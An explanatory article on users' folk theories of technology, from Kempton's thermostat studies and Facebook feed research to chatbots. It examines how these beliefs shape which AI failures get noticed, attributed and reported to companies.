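# How users' folk theories of AI models shape oversight and incident reporting

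## What folk theories are and how a failure becomes an incident report

Folk theories of AI models are users' informal explanations of how an AI system works, how one model differs from another and why a system fails. Someone who uses a chatbot or a coding assistant sees the input and output but little of what happens in between. People fill the gap from experience, reading and each other. They act on these theories when they decide which answers to check, whether to blame the software or their own wording, and whether to complain or put up with a problem. The idea comes from anthropology and cognitive science. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, took it up in the 2010s to study social media feeds and have since applied it to chatbots.

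Such explanations affect oversight, which is what people do to check, approve, interrupt or correct an AI system's work. They also affect which failures become incident reports, the records people send to a company, a public database or an authority. Companies test their systems before release but still miss faults. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic credited its users with the feedback that let it find and repair three faults in spring 2026.

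### Folk theories, mental models and technical accounts

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Kempton (1986) called a theory "folk" if a social group shares it and its members learn it from everyday experience or from one another. It is a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, yields predictions and guides behaviour. Kempton contrasted folk theory with "institutionalized" theory, which specialists use and take from scientific literature or controlled experiments. The distinction concerns where an explanation comes from, not whether it is true.

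Later researchers have not fully agreed on a definition. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, counted four in use in their field. All four describe informal knowledge, but they differ on whether a folk theory has to give causes and whether it has to be intuitive. One of them also confines folk theories to non-professionals, a restriction that fits AI badly. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, applies "folk" to the kind of explanation rather than the person giving it, so an engineer can hold both a technical account and a folk theory. One of Lin's examples is "stochastic parrots", which began as shorthand for a broad academic critique of very large language models. It became a folk theory when people took it out of that argument and used it as a complete account of what the systems are.

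A mental model is the internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict what the system will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman wrote that these pictures are usually inaccurate and only have to work. He watched people using pocket calculators press the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that needed no clearing. Several knew the extra presses were unnecessary, but the habit took almost no effort and spared them from remembering which calculator followed which rule. Norman distinguished mental models from the designer's or teacher's account of the same machine, which is meant to be accurate, consistent and complete.

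Mental models and folk theories overlap, and some writers use the terms interchangeably. A folk theory is the explanation that a person builds on a mental model. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that folk theories also include beliefs about the motives of a system's builders, such as the belief that a platform's goals conflict with the user's own. Someone who expects a chatbot to lose track of long conversations has a mental model of it, and she has a folk theory if she also believes that the company limits its memory to save money.

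### The thermostat as valve and as switch

Kempton studied home thermostats, a good subject because almost everybody has to use one without having studied it at school. He drew on exploratory interviews with 30 Michigan households, more detailed interviews with 12 people, and automatic recordings of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses.

Some of the people Kempton interviewed held what he called the feedback theory, in which the thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it reaches the set temperature. The furnace has only one speed. Others held the valve theory, in which the dial controls how fast heat flows. A well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill compared the dial to a car's accelerator, because pushing it further makes the system put out more power. Heating engineers favour the feedback theory. The two theories lead people to use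 the thermostat differently, and the feedback theory does not always lead to better choices.

| Situation | Valve theory | Feedback theory | What happens in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house is cold and you want it warm soon | Turn the dial well past the temperature you want | Set the temperature you want and wait | The furnace works no harder, but people go on feeling cold until clothes, walls and furniture warm up, so some extra heat brings comfort sooner |
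| The weather turns colder | Turn the dial up | Leave it alone | In many houses draughts and uneven heating chill some rooms, and turning the dial up helps |
| Everyone goes to bed | Turn it down, since a lower setting burns less fuel | No clear advice | Turning it down saves fuel |
| You want a steady temperature | Keep adjusting the dial | Leave it at one setting | The thermostat holds the temperature without help |

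The valve theory is right about the third row, but for the wrong reason. A high setting burns more fuel because a warmer house loses more heat through its walls, not because a valve opens wider. A person who only wants a smaller bill doesn't need to know this. One woman's husband held the feedback theory and wrongly concluded that reheating the house and everything in it each morning would use up whatever the cool night had saved. He was right that the thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, but he had no theory of heat loss.

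Kempton's comparison somewhat favors the valve theory. A person who holds the feedback theory can still turn the dial up when they feel cold, and a person who holds the valve theory could make the husband's mistake about reheating just as easily. The valve theory also has drawbacks that Kempton acknowledged. People who hold it keep adjusting the dial, and they waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down. The comparison still supports the narrower point that the truth of an explanation and the usefulness of what people do because of it need separate tests.

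The valve theory was also common. Two of the 12 people in the closer interviews held it in full, and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh survey covering 38 houses, 62% of respondents expected a cold house to warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Kempton estimated, from what he called limited studies, that 25% to 50% of the United States population held the theory. It was also hard to dislodge. During his interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old ways. Bill had a detailed theory and rules for acting on it, but he called himself ignorant about thermostats. A researcher who asks people only whether they understand a device will miss theories like his.

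A large gap in the 1986 study was that Kempton had not interviewed the households whose settings he had on record. For his follow-up, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, he put instruments in seven Michigan houses and interviewed the occupants. A couple with a nearly textbook feedback theory adjusted their dial on a regular daily schedule. In the household of a woman he calls Jonelle, who talked of turning the dial up to get "high heat", the setting varied between 50 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit with no daily pattern. Belief and behaviour matched in both houses, though Kempton cautioned that two cases cannot prove that one caused the other. Jonelle's method wasn't obviously wasteful, either. When a new head of household left the dial at one slightly higher setting the following year, the house used more energy.

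### Model, harness and serving

An AI product has three layers behind its text box, whereas a thermostat has one dial and one furnace. Any of the three layers can cause a bad answer, and users can't see them directly.

The model is a very large file of numbers that a company produces by training, a long computation over huge amounts of text. Given a passage of text, the model calculates what is likely to come next. The numbers stay fixed once training ends, so the model does not learn from its conversations, as Lin explains. When a product seems to remember a user, it is usually because other software has stored notes and added them to the text the model receives.

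That other software belongs to the harness, which is everything around the model that turns it into a product. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before the user's message), tools such as web search, the memory, and default settings such as how long the model works on a problem before answering. The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. On the office-style tasks in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92% at the first attempt inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 70% inside Codex, OpenAI's harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a bigger gap for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 68% to 34% on software repair tasks when only the harness changed.

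Gaps that large are not typical. The scores of GLM-5.1, another model in *PolyWorkBench*, differed by no more than one percentage point across harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cautions that earlier work had not measured whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same test does. Its experiments found real effects, but only in particular pairings of model and harness, and a harness that helped one model could hurt another. A user who decides that a model is bad at spreadsheets may therefore have seen the effect of a bad pairing or of chance. The pairing may not last, because popular harnesses get more than two new versions a day.

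Serving, the hardware and software that run the model and send back its answers, is the layer users hear least about, and engineers have developed a folk theory about it. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, but engineers who switch the randomness off still get different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sets out a common explanation. Computers round off as they add, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order. The lab argues that the part about the processors is mostly wrong, and its argument convinced the developer Willison. A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the batch's size varies with traffic, which changes the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible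 RL Training* (2025) describes how to fix this by rewriting the arithmetic so that batch size makes no difference. Engineers who believed the older explanation were right about the rounding and right not to count on identical answers, but the explanation was little help to anyone trying to get them.

An unchanged file does not guarantee unchanged answers, though people inside companies may also form the theory that it does. In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, and that he and his colleagues could see nowhere for drift to happen. He may well have been right about that episode. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts how faults in serving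 lowered the quality of Claude's answers in 2025, and the faults that Anthropic repaired in 2026 came from changes to the harness. Users in both years saw a degradation, meaning a fall in the quality of answers, but could not tell from the screen which layer had caused it.

### The steps from a failure to its repair

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant to total a year of invoices, and the assistant leaves out March. Several things have to happen before anyone fixes the fault.

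She has to look at the result. If she believes computers do not make arithmetic mistakes, she will paste the total into her accounts and move on.

Even if she looks, she still has to see that the total is wrong. If her theory is that AI systems fail by making things up, she may confirm that every figure on the list matches a real invoice and never notice that a month is missing.

She then judges what or who caused the failure, a step called attribution. The model may have skipped some lines, the harness may have passed on only part of the folder, a server may have been faulty, or her own request may have been unclear. If she believes that good answers depend on clever wording, she will blame herself, rephrase the request and forget the matter.

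A user who blames the product still has to tell someone, through a feedback button, an email to support or a public database. If she is sure that the company made the assistant worse on purpose to save money, she has little reason to write to the company. Her theory also shapes what she reports. A complaint that "the model got dumber" gives an engineer much less to work with than a report that lists the files and the time of the request.

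Company staff then decide which reports to investigate and in what order. An engineer who is confident that nothing has changed will read hers as the kind of complaint every product gets. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without automated tests cannot tell a real decline from noise when users say a product feels worse.

Last, someone has to act, and people look for a fault in the layer where they expect to find one. An engineer who assumes the model can't add may start rewriting the system prompt while the harness keeps dropping March.

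Each step lets through only some of the failures that reach it, so the reports a company receives are a small and biased sample of what went wrong. Some reports are also false alarms, which can be hard to distinguish from real failures. Kempton describes one in a footnote. After his team fitted a new thermostat in Jonelle's house, she felt that it needed more frequent adjustment than the old one. The researchers checked it with their instruments and had a furnace repair service check it too, but found no sign of abnormal operation. In 2026, by contrast, Claude Code users were right about the problems they described, even though Anthropic's investigators could not at first reproduce them through either the staff's own use or the company's tests.

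## What people believe about feeds and recommenders

Well before people had chatbots, they formed folk theories about software whose workings they could not see. Most of the early research on these theories concerns feeds, the lists of posts that social media sites show each user, and recommenders, which suggest songs or videos. In both, an algorithm selects and ranks items from a much larger pool. The algorithm may be a short formula or a large trained model, and companies publish little about how theirs work.

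### The filter that most users had not noticed

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The group roughly matched the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status, and all but one used the site every day. The researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted a public story, and to say whether it would appear in their own News Feed, Facebook's main list of posts. Twenty-five people (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought that if they missed a story, they had scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

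Eslami and colleagues then used a tool called FeedVis to show each person what Facebook had left out. One column listed every post the person's friends had written over a week or less, and another listed only the posts that had reached the News Feed. A second view sorted friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed. The full list was three times as long as the feed, according to Joho the Blog's *Karrie Karahalios* (2017), live notes on a talk by a team member, though the blogger warns that the notes may contain errors.

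After the comparison, 11 of the 25 users realized they had been wrong about somebody they knew. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and others thought a friend did not feel close enough to share things with them. Facebook's software had hidden the posts, but these users thought their friends were the reason they saw none, so they would have had nothing to report to Facebook.

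Most of the 15 people who knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven reasoned that Facebook must leave something out because there was too much to show. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and several pointed to the figures Facebook gives managers on how many people each post reaches. None of the six people who had never adjusted their feed knew. Years of membership made no detectable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people have to engage actively with an algorithm to discover it, not just look at its output. That is plausible, but people who know about the filter have more reason to adjust their feed, so the comparison can't establish which came first.

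Nineteen people were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the missing posts. When allowed to rearrange the results, people moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the posts. The anger mostly faded, and by the end more than half had come to appreciate the filter. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email, and 21 of those said they had begun to manipulate what they saw. Some switched to the time-ordered view, while others became choosier about clicking "like" or clicked it more often to keep a friend in view. One person stopped using Facebook. These answers are self-reported, and people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply.

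### Ten theories and an interface with seams

People kept explaining what they saw as they looked at FeedVis. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues collected those explanations in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), which describes ten folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists all ten.

| Theory | What the person believes |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see |
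| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Text, photos and videos do not travel equally far |
| Narcissus | You see more of people who resemble you |
| Original content | Your own photo spreads further than one you share from another page |
| Control panel | Your settings, and the posts you have hidden, shape the feed |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly can bury everyone else |
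| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything about you, and nobody can know how |
| Randomness | Chance picks the posts |

People could agree that a factor mattered but disagree about its effect. One participant found that plain text reached more people than a photo or video, whereas the notes on Karahalios's talk list photos and films as the favoured formats.

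FeedVis is an interface with "seams", visible hints about how an automated system works. Designers usually hide such details so that a product feels effortless. With these hints, users could quickly develop theories about the system, and they made plans based on those theories. The hints also changed what some people believed about Facebook. According to Joho the Blog, some came to think the company had been wise to remove uninteresting material.

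People could not always act on their theories. When the researchers asked participants how they would take control of their feeds, they drew on only the personal engagement and control panel theories, Quartz reports, and eight of the 40 could think of no way to change anything. Whether a theory is useful depends on what a person is trying to do. A reader can't do much with the popularity theory, but in the 2015 interviews four people were already using ideas of this kind to get their own posts seen, for example by commenting on them.

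The seams showed which posts Facebook had dropped but not why. A person who quickly forms a theory from such a hint may still be wrong, and Eslami and colleagues could not check the theories against Facebook's rules, which by then weighed close to 100,000 factors. Eslami's doctoral thesis, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (2019), reports an experiment on software that filters reviews. Telling people more about how the software made a decision helped them understand the decision but did not change whether they agreed with it.

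Acting on a wrong theory could be unfair to other people. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures appeared so often because other users liked them. They also mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked commercial words higher.

### Theories about an algorithm that did not exist

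In February 2016, BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to stop showing tweets in chronological order and let an algorithm rank them by relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 English-language tweets from five days of the protest for *Algorithms ruin everything*. They and their assistants classified about 10,000 by hand, then used those to train software to classify the rest. Of the hand-classified tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

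Only 23% of the hand-classified tweets contained any theory about what the algorithm would do. DeVito and colleagues divided these theories into two groups. In an operational folk theory, the algorithm chooses posts by a particular criterion, such as their popularity, their relevance to the user or the company's own interests. An abstract folk theory is only a belief that the algorithm will have some effect. Examples include the tweet that gave the paper its title and a complaint that Twitter will turn into Facebook. About 31% of the theories were operational and the rest were abstract.

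DeVito and colleagues traced the anger to violated expectations. Users had settled ideas of what Twitter was for and saw the rumoured change as a threat to that purpose. Some named what they would lose, such as following a match live or hearing about an earthquake as it happened. Many more expressed only anger. Operational theories appeared in the specific complaints more often than chance would predict, as did abstract theories in the general outbursts.

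This suggests that people with a more detailed theory make more useful complaints, but the evidence is limited. Nearly half of the specific complaints that contained a theory relied on an abstract one, that the algorithm would replace chronological order. Their writers could say exactly what they stood to lose without knowing how the new ranking would work, and an engineer could have learned something from these complaints. DeVito and colleagues also acknowledge that people may settle on a complaint first and then find a theory to fit it.

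The protest also shows that people can have a theory about a system they have never used. Nobody had seen the timeline that BuzzFeed described, because Twitter had not built it. Twitter eventually added only some small features that promoted relevant tweets.

### Where theories come from and what happens when a platform changes

People may not get their ideas about feeds from observation alone. For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at a university in the American Midwest about the site where each posted most often (Facebook, Instagram or Twitter). The interviewer made a card for each factor that the participant thought might decide who saw their posts, and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the site worked. Most people made a ranked list or a simple flowchart. The interviewer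 then asked where the idea on each card had come from.

People drew their theories from the platform, for example by experimenting with posts and watching what happened, and from outside sources such as the news and friends. Most theories combined several sources, and some people changed theirs much more readily than others. Whether people kept a theory depended more on whether it helped them present themselves as they wished than on whether it was correct.

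The cards drew out more detail than a tweet can hold, but they may also have suggested ideas to participants. After the first round, the interviewer handed over extra cards with factors from earlier research, such as celebrity status or location, and asked participants to adjust their models. Participants could leave these cards out, but if they used one, it is hard to know whether they thought the factor mattered before they saw the card.

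A user's theory of a feed can stop working when the company changes its software. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, gives the example of a young queer woman who depends on Facebook for support but has not come out to her family. She believes that Facebook sends posts to people whose "likes" suggest an interest in the subject, so she labels her own posts with words her family would never care about. This works for a month. Then Facebook changes something without telling her, and her family may start to see the posts.

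DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users through seven weeks of questions and follow-up interviews to see how people handle changes to a platform. How they adapted depended on how complex their theories were and on their relationship with the platform. Popowski and colleagues summarize this work as showing that a person who believes only that an algorithm has some broad power can use that belief to decide whether to stay or leave, but not to adapt. Others know concrete details about parts of the system but not how the whole works, and this is often enough to get by.

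DeVito counted as a change any difference that users perceived and thought might affect them, whether or not the company had altered anything. This definition suits a study of how people adapt, since they act on what they notice, but it wouldn't help an engineer sorting through complaints, who needs to know whether the software changed. The same difficulty arises in Cotter's work on shadowbanning, the suspected practice of hiding a user's posts without telling them.

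### Spotify as a companion and TikTok as a strainer

Recommenders give people another reason to theorize, because their suggestions can feel like judgements about who the user is. Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues (2020) studied the music service Spotify in Costa Rica for *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*. They interviewed 30 people, held four focus groups with 22 users and asked people to draw how they thought the recommendations worked. The two main theories they found were that Spotify is a social being that watches its listeners and recommends music based on what it sees, and that it is a machine listeners can train.

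Some people held both theories. Under the training theory, the obvious thing for a listener to do is play and "like" more of the music they want to hear. Siles and colleagues argue that both theories give people ways to exercise power over the recommendations or to resist them. *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* identifies seven theories rather than two, based on interviews with 19 Spotify users in Canada and the United States. Costa Ricans may think about Spotify differently, but the count also depends on how finely researchers divide what people tell them, so it makes little sense to compare the totals.

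Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States about the For You page, the app's stream of recommended videos. The participants believed that the algorithm suppressed content connected with marginalized groups, including those defined by race, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ identity. Karizat and colleagues called this the identity strainer theory. Participants changed how they used TikTok, both to make their recommendations fit how they saw themselves and to resist the suppression they perceived. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be* (2025) extends the theory with the experiences of Black femme creators, who described how the platform pushes them into narrow stereotypes.

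Fifteen interviews cannot establish whether TikTok suppressed these groups. But if the users are right, they have found a serious harm that an outsider would struggle to see, and user-driven audits sometimes start from such a suspicion.

### How common and how accurate the theories are

The interviews and the protest tweets are good evidence that certain theories exist, but much weaker evidence of how many people hold them. The finding that 62.5% of users did not know about Facebook's filter comes from 40 people in one area. They were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would leave a plausible range of about 47% to 76%. The finding is also old, and DeVito cites later work in which people were more aware of algorithms. The #RIPTwitter figures come from a far larger collection, but they are shares of tweets by people who chose to join a protest.

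How researchers look for folk theories may also affect what they find. DeVito and colleagues found nothing in the tweets as detailed as the theories from the Facebook interviews, and suggested that the two methods may reveal different things. An hour-long interview gives a person time to work out an explanation, perhaps for the first time. A tweet may be closer to what people ordinarily think, but it has little room for detail, and a user who doesn't mention a mechanism may still have one in mind.

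Surveys can reach more people. For *What's the Folk Theory* (2017), French and Hancock ran three studies, the largest with 3,375 people. They collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds and used statistics to group them into underlying theories. Metaphors are easy to collect in bulk and show how people feel about a feed, but they are less useful for finding out which posts a person expects to see at the top.

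None of these methods tests whether users' beliefs are accurate, and outsiders rarely know how a commercial platform's algorithms work. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the algorithms themselves.

### Predicting a ranking without understanding it

Popowski and colleagues built 25 ranking algorithms and tested whether 1,250 people in the United States could predict what the algorithms would do. They hypothesized that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets three criteria. They registered this hypothesis and their experimental plan in advance.

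An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind when people see the results. It is compact if people can think of what it does as a single idea. A feed that ranks by likes, views and reposts together can be compact, because many people think of them all as "engagement". An algorithm is aligned if it applies the idea as people would. People whose sense of what is funny differs from the algorithm's measure of humour cannot predict how it ranks jokes, even if they know that it ranks by humour.

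Each participant studied a feed of political posts from Twitter (now X) that one of the algorithms had ranked. They saw posts from the top and bottom of the ranking but no description of the rule. They then practised on pairs of posts, choosing the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher and learning after each choice whether they were right. In the final test they did the same without feedback. Guessing would give 50%, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer above that.

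People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three criteria (availability, compactness and alignment) and 54% of the time when it did not. Meeting only one or two of the criteria had no detectable effect. The lowest accuracy for an algorithm that met all three was 79.6%, and the highest for any other was 61.6%.

| How the algorithm ordered posts | How it worked | Criterion it failed | Correct predictions |
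|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes first | A count | None | About 80% or more |
| Best written first | GPT-4o, a large language model, scored each post | None | About 80% or more |
| Most uses of words like "I" and "we" first | A count | Available | Close to chance |
| Likes minus twenty times reposts, divided by views | Arithmetic | Compact | Close to chance |
| Most caring first | A smaller language model of middling accuracy scored each post | Aligned | Close to chance |

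A complex algorithm can be easier to predict than a simple one. Nobody can follow the calculations inside GPT-4o, but when it ranks posts by how well they are written, people can often predict the results because most of them can recognize a well-written post. Ranking political news by counting pronouns is trivial for a computer, but the results are hard to predict because hardly anyone would think of that criterion.

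When people could not find the rule, they assumed familiar ones. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and reposts, 44% thought these played a part, and 19% wrongly thought the time of posting did. This fits the Facebook interviews, in which engagement theories were prominent. Because people credit engagement whether or not it matters, a theory's popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

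More than 50 participants described adding factors after getting a practice question wrong. One started with the date, then added engagement, then politics. These participants seldom explained how the factors combined, so their theories could fit almost any result. Popowski and colleagues suspect that this leaves some users too confident in loose collections of beliefs that they never test as a whole.

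Many participants predicted well with the wrong theory, much as Kempton's householders could run a furnace with a false theory of the thermostat. One woman predicted that the post with fewer words would rank first and scored 87%, although her algorithm used the formula of likes, reposts and views. The shorter posts happened to be the ones that tended to rank higher under that formula. Across the experiment, only 133 people, about 11%, described the rule correctly or nearly so. Of these, 125 were among the roughly 250 whose algorithm met all three criteria. Those who described the rule perfectly averaged 97.5%, so the rule was harder to find than to apply.

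The three criteria are not fully independent of the result. Alignment means that a person and an algorithm apply an idea in the same way, so anyone who has the right idea will predict well almost by definition. The theory is not entirely circular, because nearly everyone failed to predict the pronoun counter even though it was aligned. But the researchers themselves judged which algorithms met which criteria, and a company would have to judge its own product in the same way before it could use the theory.

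Real feeds are also harder to predict. The test compared posts on the same subject that the algorithm had ranked very differently, and the algorithms were not personalized and did not change during the test. Popowski and colleagues also caution that predicting an algorithm is a different task from catching its errors, which often takes some knowledge of how it works inside. Their participants could see the posts that the algorithm had ranked lowest, whereas Facebook users in 2015 never saw the lowest-ranked posts in their feeds.

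## What people believe about chatbots

People have to work out how a feed was put together from the list it shows them. Because a chatbot answers in sentences, they can also explain what it does by drawing on what they know about other people's minds or by asking the chatbot about itself.

### Reading a mind into the machine

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel "theory of mind". In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* compares this with "theory of machine", a person's beliefs about what an intelligent system can do, what information it uses and how it will behave. People learned to converse by talking to other people, so they easily apply theory of mind to a chatbot.

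People's beliefs about a chatbot affect how they see its faults. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues on nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science, or long experience of chatbots, treated these answers as errors and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had acted of its own accord, and found this uncanny. An error is something to report to the company, but people who think the chatbot has a will of its own may not think of the company at all. People also mix ideas about minds and machines when an answer seems manipulative, according to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), and this affects whom they blame.

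### Asking a chatbot why

A chatbot asked to explain its answer will nearly always give a reason. Suppose the bookkeeper whose assistant left out March asks it why. The model calculates a reply from the text of the conversation, which now includes its own wrong total. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this is a separate calculation, and nothing guarantees that it draws on whatever produced the first answer. The reply may be a plausible story based only on that answer. If the harness passed on only eleven months of invoices, the conversation may not show this.

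*ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes asking ChatGPT about its advice to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT had never given this advice but apologized for it anyway. The blogger complains that even journalists treat such apologies and explanations as evidence.

A model can also describe a fault well and still have it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how six recent models judged a writer's age, then told each model the correct answer and asked it to explain its reasoning. The model that relied most on stereotypes also mentioned them far more often than any other model in its explanations, in 68 of 114 sessions.

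These explanations can still help users predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answer to a variation, such as whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted better when they could also read the model's explanation. The models were older, however, and an explanation could help people predict the next answer by showing which facts the model tends to bring up, without revealing what went wrong in an earlier answer.

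Explanations also make people more willing to take advice. In-Mind's article describes an experiment in which people estimated numbers with help from ChatGPT. They gave its advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, but less when the explanation hinted that the advice was poor. So people read explanations critically, but they can only react to weaknesses the explanation reveals.

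### How people build their theories

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to find out how laypeople explain chatbots. Participants' folk theories covered three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what people expect of it. People formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. They then based their strategies for using chatbots on these theories.

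People can be misled when they infer how a machine works from the terms used to describe it. For example, a person who hears "machine learning" could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that a chatbot learns from every conversation. Focus groups suit research on folk theories because people often pick up these theories from one another. For the same reason, a confident participant can introduce a theory that others in the group did not hold before.

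Drawings show more exactly which parts of a system people have in mind. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States who had used chatbots. Each person went through the steps of booking a New York hotel twice under a made-up identity, once with Google's Gemini, which searched through Google's own hotel service, and once with ChatGPT using an add-on from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their information went. Wang and colleagues found four mental models, which they named after the chatbot's role in each.

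| Mental model | Where the person thinks the information goes | People who held it for Gemini | People who held it for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | To the chatbot, which runs the booking and passes data to its parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | Through the chatbot to the parent company, which deals with the add-on | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | To the parent company, because the chatbot and the company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
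| Agent | From the chatbot straight to the add-on | 9 | 21 |

When they used ChatGPT, all 21 people left out OpenAI, the company that runs it. Nine left out Google when they used Gemini. The key player model doesn't show the add-on as a separate part. Only the medium model separates the chatbot, company and add-on, and Wang and colleagues consider even that model incomplete or inaccurate because other organizations may also hold the data.

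Twenty people had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues link this to people's simpler picture of how ChatGPT worked, since they could see from the Expedia logo who was handling the search. But the results suggest that this simplicity is only part of the reason. Of the nine people who held the agent model for both products, eight worried about Gemini and three about ChatGPT. They imagined their data taking the same route in both products but worried about different companies. The products also worked differently. ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's site to finish the booking, while Gemini appeared to complete it.

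The interviews were about personal data rather than faulty answers. Still, a person whose understanding of ChatGPT leaves out OpenAI might complain to Expedia about a mistake the model made.

### Machines, tools and companions

People also hear about chatbots from advertisements, news stories and teachers. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether such messages change what people believe. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults without specialized knowledge of AI or computer science and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video under five minutes long, and the fourth watched no video.

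The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, an ending and a short account of how language models learn from data. They differed only in the middle section, where one presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Chen and colleagues based them on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain complex behaviour by its physical causes, its purpose or the intentions behind it.

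Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The companion group gave higher ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for physical capacities were near the bottom of the scale in every group. The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained without those five, so people had also attributed capacities to language models that the video hadn't mentioned.

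A rise of half a point is modest, and even the companion group rated emotions low. The machine and tool videos did not detectably change the mental capacities people attributed to the models, but both made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. The tool group trusted the models' output more than the companion group did (4.77 versus 4.31).

That last result complicates the common worry that people trust a chatbot more when it seems human. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected the public's metaphors for AI, found that people who saw AI as warm or competent trusted it more. But "thief" is also a human metaphor, and it often reflected fears that AI steals creative work. Trust may depend less on whether people believe a chatbot has a mind than on what sort of mind they believe it has.

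In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, again with a group that watched nothing, and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One, for example, began by confirming that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there. The researchers counted participants as relying on Theta when their final answer matched Theta's.

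The companion video again raised the mental capacities people attributed to language models, but the choice of video made no detectable difference to overall reliance. Every group agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85% when Theta's responses were consistent to 62% when they were contradictory. The drop was larger in the machine group, from 87% to 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

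People who watch for contradictions do not necessarily catch errors. Half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so a person who rejected them all would often have been wrong. People agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, though that difference could be chance. The main analysis did not test whether any video helped people spot wrong answers that were consistent, which contain no internal clue to the error.

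Using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. Viewers who had then worked with Theta rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet used it. Theta was unusually unreliable, so a few minutes with a better system might not have had this effect. The study also measured beliefs shortly after a single video, whereas people outside an experiment hear many conflicting messages over months.

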